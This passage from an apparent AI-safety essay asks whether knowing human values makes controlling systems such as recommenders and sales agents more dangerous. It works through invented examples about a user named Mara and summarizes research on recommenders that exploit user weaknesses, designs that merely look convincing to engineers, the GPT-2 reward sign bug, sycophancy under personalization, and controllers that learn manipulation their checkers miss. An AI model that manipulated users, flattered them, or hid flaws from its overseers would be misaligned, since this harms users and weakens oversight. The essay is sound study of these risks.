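- **If the service keeps its old aim,** it needs a harmful option that the concept rates at 0 or more. About 2.3% of them meet this standard, or 23 options, and it picks the most engaging of these. Mara is almost certain to be harmed.
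- **If Mara's welfare has replaced the old aim,** the service picks the option with the highest estimate. The best-looking harmful option scores about +1.2 on average and the film about +3, so it picks the film about 95% of the time.

Both services use the same concept. The constrained service uses it only to rule out options that fail, then ranks the rest by how well they hold attention, which in this example favours harm. The service with the new aim also favours overrated options, but it picks a harmful one only if that option looks better than the best good one. Replacing the aim therefore reduces the pressure on the concept but doesn't remove it, because with a million harmful options, the best-looking one would score about +2.9 and rival the film.

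Builders who keep the old aim could require a safety margin, such as an estimate of at least +2. The chance that any of the 1,000 harmful options passed would then fall to about 3%, but the check would also reject the film 16% of the time. A more accurate concept would ease this trade-off, and a wider search would worsen it.

### Making the system search less hard

The remaining possibility is to make the system search less hard for the best option. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* describes agents that try to bring the expected value of some quantity to a set target instead of maximizing it. A service that targets a 50% chance that Mara keeps watching could stop searching at the film. It would not need to check another thousand options for one that reaches 80%.

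Choosing partly at random would help too. Suppose a catalogue has 9,000 harmless options, which all pass the check, and 1,000 harmful ones, ten of which pass by mistake. As before, the harmful options hold attention best.

| How the service chooses among the 9,010 options that pass | Chance of a harmful choice |
|---|---|
| The most engaging option | 100% |
| At random from the most engaging 1% | 11% |
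| At random from the most engaging 10% | 1.1% |
| At random from all of them | 0.11% |

Only about one in 900 of the options that pass the check is harmful, so nearly all the danger here comes from how the service selects among them. Choosing from a wider range reduces viewing somewhat but makes the same imperfect check far more useful. Even at a 0.11% risk each evening, Mara would have about a one in three chance of at least one harmful evening in a year. That would be bearable for a lost night's sleep but not for the loss of her savings, so grave and irreversible harms would still need a stricter check.

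Milder optimisation depends on most available options being harmless. A service that picks at random from a catalogue of films can rely on that, but a sales agent that invents its own arguments can't unless its designers control how it produces them. Shah's doubts about search apply here. A system that compares only ten plans puts little pressure on the check, but the habits that generated those plans may already favour manipulation. A target doesn't prevent this either, because a sales agent may mislead customers without trying to maximise anything if that is the easiest way to meet its quota.

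## Whether knowledge of human values makes a controlling system more dangerous

A controller can limit itself for Mara's sake only if it has an accurate concept of what she values. But it can also use that concept to work out what she would make sacrifices to keep and what she is afraid of losing. If the builders fail to connect the concept to the controller's decisions, or connect it wrongly, they may only have made the controller better at exploiting her.

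### What a recommender does with what it knows

Gorman and Armstrong argue that an unfinished or restricted AI is safest when it knows a lot about people's preferences and little about their irrationalities, the weaknesses that lead them to act against those preferences. They illustrate this with a simulated video recommender.

Ten numbers between 0 and 1 describe each of the day's 1,000 randomly generated videos. Five measure things a user might enjoy, such as genre and characters, and five measure tricks, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching numbers for tastes and five for weaknesses. Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between the video and the user's weaknesses. The user finishes the video with probability

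exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the user, and doing something else is worth 0. A video therefore benefits the user only if Δ_R² is below 0.1. Here are two invented videos:

| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance of finishing | Worth if watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the user's tastes | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.52 | +5 |
| Close to the user's weaknesses | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.78 | −5 |

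The recommender earns 1 point for each finished video, so it picks the second. When it doesn't know all ten of the user's numbers, it generates a thousand imaginary users and gives more weight to those who would have behaved as the real user has so far. It picks the video with the highest weighted chance of being finished. Gorman and Armstrong averaged the results over 150 users.

| What the recommender knows at the start | Videos finished | Value to the user |
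|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Under 40% at first, then rising | Negative |
| Tastes only | More than with no knowledge | Least negative at first, then worsening |
| Weaknesses only | The same as with tastes only | Very negative at first, then improving |
| Both | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| Both, and it picks what the user would prefer | About 46% | About +3 |

A recommender that has information only about a user's tastes can attract her only by offering something close to what she wants. But it also learns from every result. If she abandons a video that suits her tastes perfectly, the recommender can infer that the video's tricks don't work on her. Eventually it has learned her weaknesses too, and it treats her as the fully informed recommender does.

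In contrast, the recommender that starts with knowledge of a user's weaknesses does less harm as it learns their tastes. It finds videos that match both, and the harm shrinks towards −2.4. So learning about preferences helped users when the system already knew how to exploit them, even though its objective stayed the same. The objective also mattered, because the last two recommenders in the table have the same information but their users' results differ by more than 5 points.

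In another version, the recommender learned one of the user's ten numbers, chosen at random, whenever the user rejected a video. At first it performed as badly as the recommender that knew nothing, but it soon performed almost as well as the one that knew everything. Gorman and Armstrong worry that a real system could store such clues for years without being able to interpret them, then become much more influential as soon as it learned how.

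### How far the result depends on the model

Tastes and weaknesses enter the formula for finishing a video in the same way, so knowing either one produces the same viewing figures. This symmetry also largely explains the figure of −2.4. A 77% chance of finishing means the two squared distances add up to about 0.26, or 0.13 each by symmetry. Watching such a video is worth 10 − 13 = −3, and −3 × 0.77 is about −2.3.

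The result that users lose overall therefore depends on where the researchers set the break-even point. If watching were worth 15 − 100Δ_R², the recommenders would make the same choices, but the fully informed one would leave users at about +1.5 and the one that served their preferences at about +5.3. Maximizing engagement would still be worse for users than serving their preferences, but it would no longer leave them worse off than watching nothing.

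Weaknesses could also affect viewing more or less than tastes do. If they had no effect, the most engaging video would always be the one the user preferred. The stronger their effect, the further a fully informed recommender departs from what the user likes in order to exploit the user's weaknesses.

The advantage of knowing tastes first doesn't depend on exact symmetry, but it does depend on a system being able to use knowledge of tastes only to satisfy them, which is much less realistic. A sales agent who knows that Mara loves her children can recommend a safer car, but can also frighten her into buying insurance she doesn't need. The simulation doesn't include this kind of manipulation.

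Kleinberg and colleagues assume instead that a user's reflective side wants only a certain number of items, and that anything the impulsive side watches after that wastes her time. Suppose each wanted item is worth 1 to Mara after allowing for her time, and each unwanted item is worth -1. The numbers below are invented, but the averages follow from the model.

| The service's content | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Worth of a session to Mara |
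|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| More that she values | 10 | 1 | +9 |
| More that tempts her | 5 | 4 | +1 |
| Even more temptation | 5 | 9 | −4 |

Both kinds of change lengthen Mara's sessions, but in the last row she foresees that a visit will do her more harm than good and stays away. The users in Gorman and Armstrong's simulation can't leave, which removes one reason that even an indifferent service would have to take their tastes into account.

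### The case against human models

In their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that researchers should put more effort into AI systems that don't model people. Their first concern is how people would check the work of a system that does.

One example is an AI that designs a city's transport network. Before building anything, engineers test the AI on imaginary cities and judge its designs. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about the engineers, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it also models the engineers, it may have found a design that merely appeals to them.

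Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the AI's designs are good and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If they approve only 10% of the bad designs, 93% of the approved designs will be good, so approval is strong evidence that a design is good. Now suppose the AI learns to make bad designs look convincing, so that the engineers approve 80% of them despite being just as careful. Only 63% of the approved designs will then be good, so approval is weaker evidence.

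Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to studying past exam papers instead of the subject. They acknowledge that avoiding human models doesn't fully remove the problem, because engineers who keep rejecting flawed designs and adjusting the AI may still end up with a design whose flaws they can't see. But this process favors hidden flaws less strongly than a system that searches for convincing designs itself.

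They also argue that modelling people is a small step from manipulating them, since a good psychological model reveals which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they will miss. Garrabrant later explained that the main difficulty is telling the two apart from outside. Overseers might be able to check that a physics system is thinking only about physics, but they would find it much harder to check that a system thinking about people was doing so for a good purpose. When the video service predicts that an episode will leave Mara lonely, it may be avoiding harm or choosing the best moment to sell her a subscription.

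Knowledge of values can also attract threats from outsiders. If a system cares about Mara, someone can demand something from it by threatening to hurt her, but a system that counts only viewing would have no reason to comply. Kumar and Garrabrant add two more speculative risks: a detailed model of a person might be able to suffer, and it might act as an agent with its own aims.

### When the objective has the wrong sign

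One striking argument that knowledge of human values makes a system more dangerous concerns programming errors. If the sign of its objective is reversed, a system that solves abstract puzzles will solve them badly, but a system that aims at human welfare will use everything it knows about people to make their lives worse.

*Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an accident of this kind at OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model with 774 million parameters to continue text in ways that people rated highly, such as by sounding positive. A bug introduced during a rewrite of the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty that kept the model close to natural language. As a result, training pushed the model toward the lowest ratings while its writing stayed fluent.

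The instructions told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep while it trained and discovered the problem only after training had finished. OpenAI suggests that a cord like the one Toyota's factory workers can pull to stop the production line might have prevented this, presumably because the raters would have noticed the problem first.

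The accident supports Kumar and Garrabrant's argument, because the model had to learn what people disliked in order to find the worst output. The error was also obvious to anyone who looked. A system that detects when people are checking it and hides its behaviour until people can no longer correct it would be more worrying.

The damage also depends on how builders use the value concept. Suppose the video service could show Mara something so distressing that it would be worth −50 to her. She would probably turn it off.

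| Option | Chance that Mara keeps watching | Worth to Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Cliffhanger series | 0.8 | −2 |
| Quiz show | 0.7 | +0.5 |
| Film | 0.5 | +3 |
| Distressing video | 0.1 | −50 |

A service designed only to maximize viewing picks the series rather than the distressing video. If the builders replace that aim with Mara's welfare but accidentally make the service minimize her welfare, it picks the distressing video. If they keep the old aim and reverse only the constraint, the service can show her only the two harmful options, and it picks the more engaging one, the series. In this case, the reversed constraint does no more harm than no constraint. It would do more harm if the quiz were the most engaging option, because it would rule the quiz out.

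Replacing the system's aim puts less pressure on an imperfect value concept than adding a constraint does. But this example gives a reason to prefer the constraint, because a system with a reversed aim would pursue harm rather than just be permitted to cause it.

### Why avoiding human models is difficult

Rohin Shah replied that AI systems without human models would be much less useful. He measures the information a system needs to pick the right behaviour in bits, each of which halves the number of options. Picking from a million options takes about 20 bits. A general rule such as "avoid large side effects" provides only a few, and most of the rest has to come from information about what people want. A system with enough of that information understands people well, whether or not its designers meant to give it a human model.

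If one developer avoids human models, competitors can build more useful systems that have them. Shah therefore thinks the approach would help only in unusual circumstances, such as strong international coordination or one developer having a large lead.

He also thinks it would sacrifice a valuable kind of oversight. People can judge both an AI's results and how it reached them. Judging its reasoning can catch dangerous methods before they cause harm, but the AI can learn a great deal from these judgements about the people making them. An AI trained without such feedback would learn less about people, but it might reason in ways they couldn't understand.

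Shah accepts that a scientific AI with little knowledge of people could be safer while it was only slightly more capable than they are. He worries much more about a far more capable one. If it sought more resources, it could learn about people very quickly, and nothing in its training would have taught it to act on their behalf. He still favours steering AI towards work such as physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.

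Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge many of these difficulties, including that even a transport network is designed for people and that puzzles contain clues about whoever set them. They present their arguments as reasons for more research, not as a decisive case against human models.

A system built to control people, such as a sales agent, has to predict them to do its job, so its developers can avoid modelling people only by not building it. If they start from a language model, that model has already learned about people from text. *Preference Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) found evidence that a few specialised attention heads carry information about a user's preferences. Strengthening these heads made the models' answers more personalised without further training, but it could also exaggerate a narrow or mistaken picture of the user.

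### What information about individuals adds

How much danger knowledge of human values adds depends on how much more influence it gives a system that can already persuade people. So far, it seems to add very little influence in political conversations. In experiments reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue.

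Some models received a person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and some had also been trained on personal data such as age and political party. This information increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 percentage points, and no method of using it added more than 1 point. Telling a model to offer facts and evidence increased persuasion by 2.29 points over a plain instruction to be persuasive. Telling it to reframe arguments in moral terms worked less well than the plain instruction. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

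Other results are more mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals for donations raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, so a persuader has a reason to model people accurately. None of these experiments gave an AI the years of records about someone's weaknesses that a large video service might have.

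Several studies from 2026 suggest that personal information can change an assistant's behaviour even when nobody has asked it to persuade. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested how often 14 models agreed with users whom they should have corrected or challenged. Putting a short profile of the user before the question raised this rate by an average of 6.97 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, so the models were responding to how well the profile fit the question and not just to extra text.

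The users were artificial, so the figures don't show how often this happens in practice. But they match the earlier worry that a system may track what people approve of instead of what they value. How a system stores information can also matter. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that models flattered users more when a memory system extracted facts about them than when the models read the earlier conversations.

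Naming a good value in the objective doesn't solve this either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write scoring rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, then trained a small model on the scores. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated users' views, and those for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided correcting users who were wrong. The researchers picked 20 values likely to increase unwarranted agreement. For all 20, emphasising the value produced more unwarranted agreement than suppressing it, by 2.95 points on average. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased unwarranted agreement and others reduced it.

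People's reactions to personalised assistants seem to depend on more than what the assistant knows about them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked with a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. How close they felt to it and how useful they found it changed mainly because they talked to it repeatedly, but personalisation affected their attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. A chatbot that learns more when people confide in it could therefore gain influence gradually, even if its first profile of them has little effect.

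In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that developers can manage these risks. Systems trained on everyone's averaged preferences also influence people by pushing them towards the majority's norms. She proposes letting assistants adapt their style and level of detail freely, requiring safeguards on sensitive topics, and keeping facts and safety rules the same for everyone.

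These limits would prevent some obvious abuses, such as telling Mara something false because she would like to hear it, but they wouldn't remove a controller's reason to manipulate her. A service could state only accurate facts and still choose the tone most likely to keep her awake. Limits on what an assistant may personalise therefore work best when its objective gives it little reason to exploit what it knows.

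### When the knowledge is worth the risk

Developers deciding whether to add a value concept to a controller have to consider what it would do without one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service already exploits Mara's weaknesses and leaves her welfare at −2 each evening. If the service's aim is replaced with her welfare, she ends at +3. If the replacement has no effect, the service may use its new knowledge to exploit her more effectively, leaving her at −4. If the sign is wrong, so that the service works to reduce her welfare, she ends at −50.

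The table shows how likely the replacement has to be to succeed before adding the concept benefits Mara on average.

| What the service knew before | No risk of a wrong sign | 1% risk of a wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| Her weaknesses but not her values | Above 29% | Above 35% |
| Both | Above 0% | Above 10% |

In the second row, the service already has the knowledge, so a failed attempt leaves Mara at −2 rather than −4. A controller built on a language model is closer to this case, because leaving its value concept unused wouldn't remove its knowledge of people. If developers taught human values to a recommender trained only on clicks, they would be adding knowledge that could protect people but could also be used against them.

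A more powerful system changes the calculation because its mistakes can do more damage. If a reversed aim made Mara lose 500 points instead of 50, a 1% risk of it would outweigh any possible benefit in both rows. The builders would first have to make such errors much less likely, for example by testing the concept on outcomes everyone agrees are terrible and keeping an independent way to stop the system.

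The builders could also keep the value knowledge in a separate model that checks the controller's choices, which would make the check more independent, provided the controller hadn't learned to predict it. Williams and colleagues tried something similar by having language models remove harmful conversations from a chatbot's training data. This reduced harm in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation that the judges missed. A separate checker is therefore safer if the builders don't train the controller on its verdicts, because that training also teaches the controller what the checker fails to catch.
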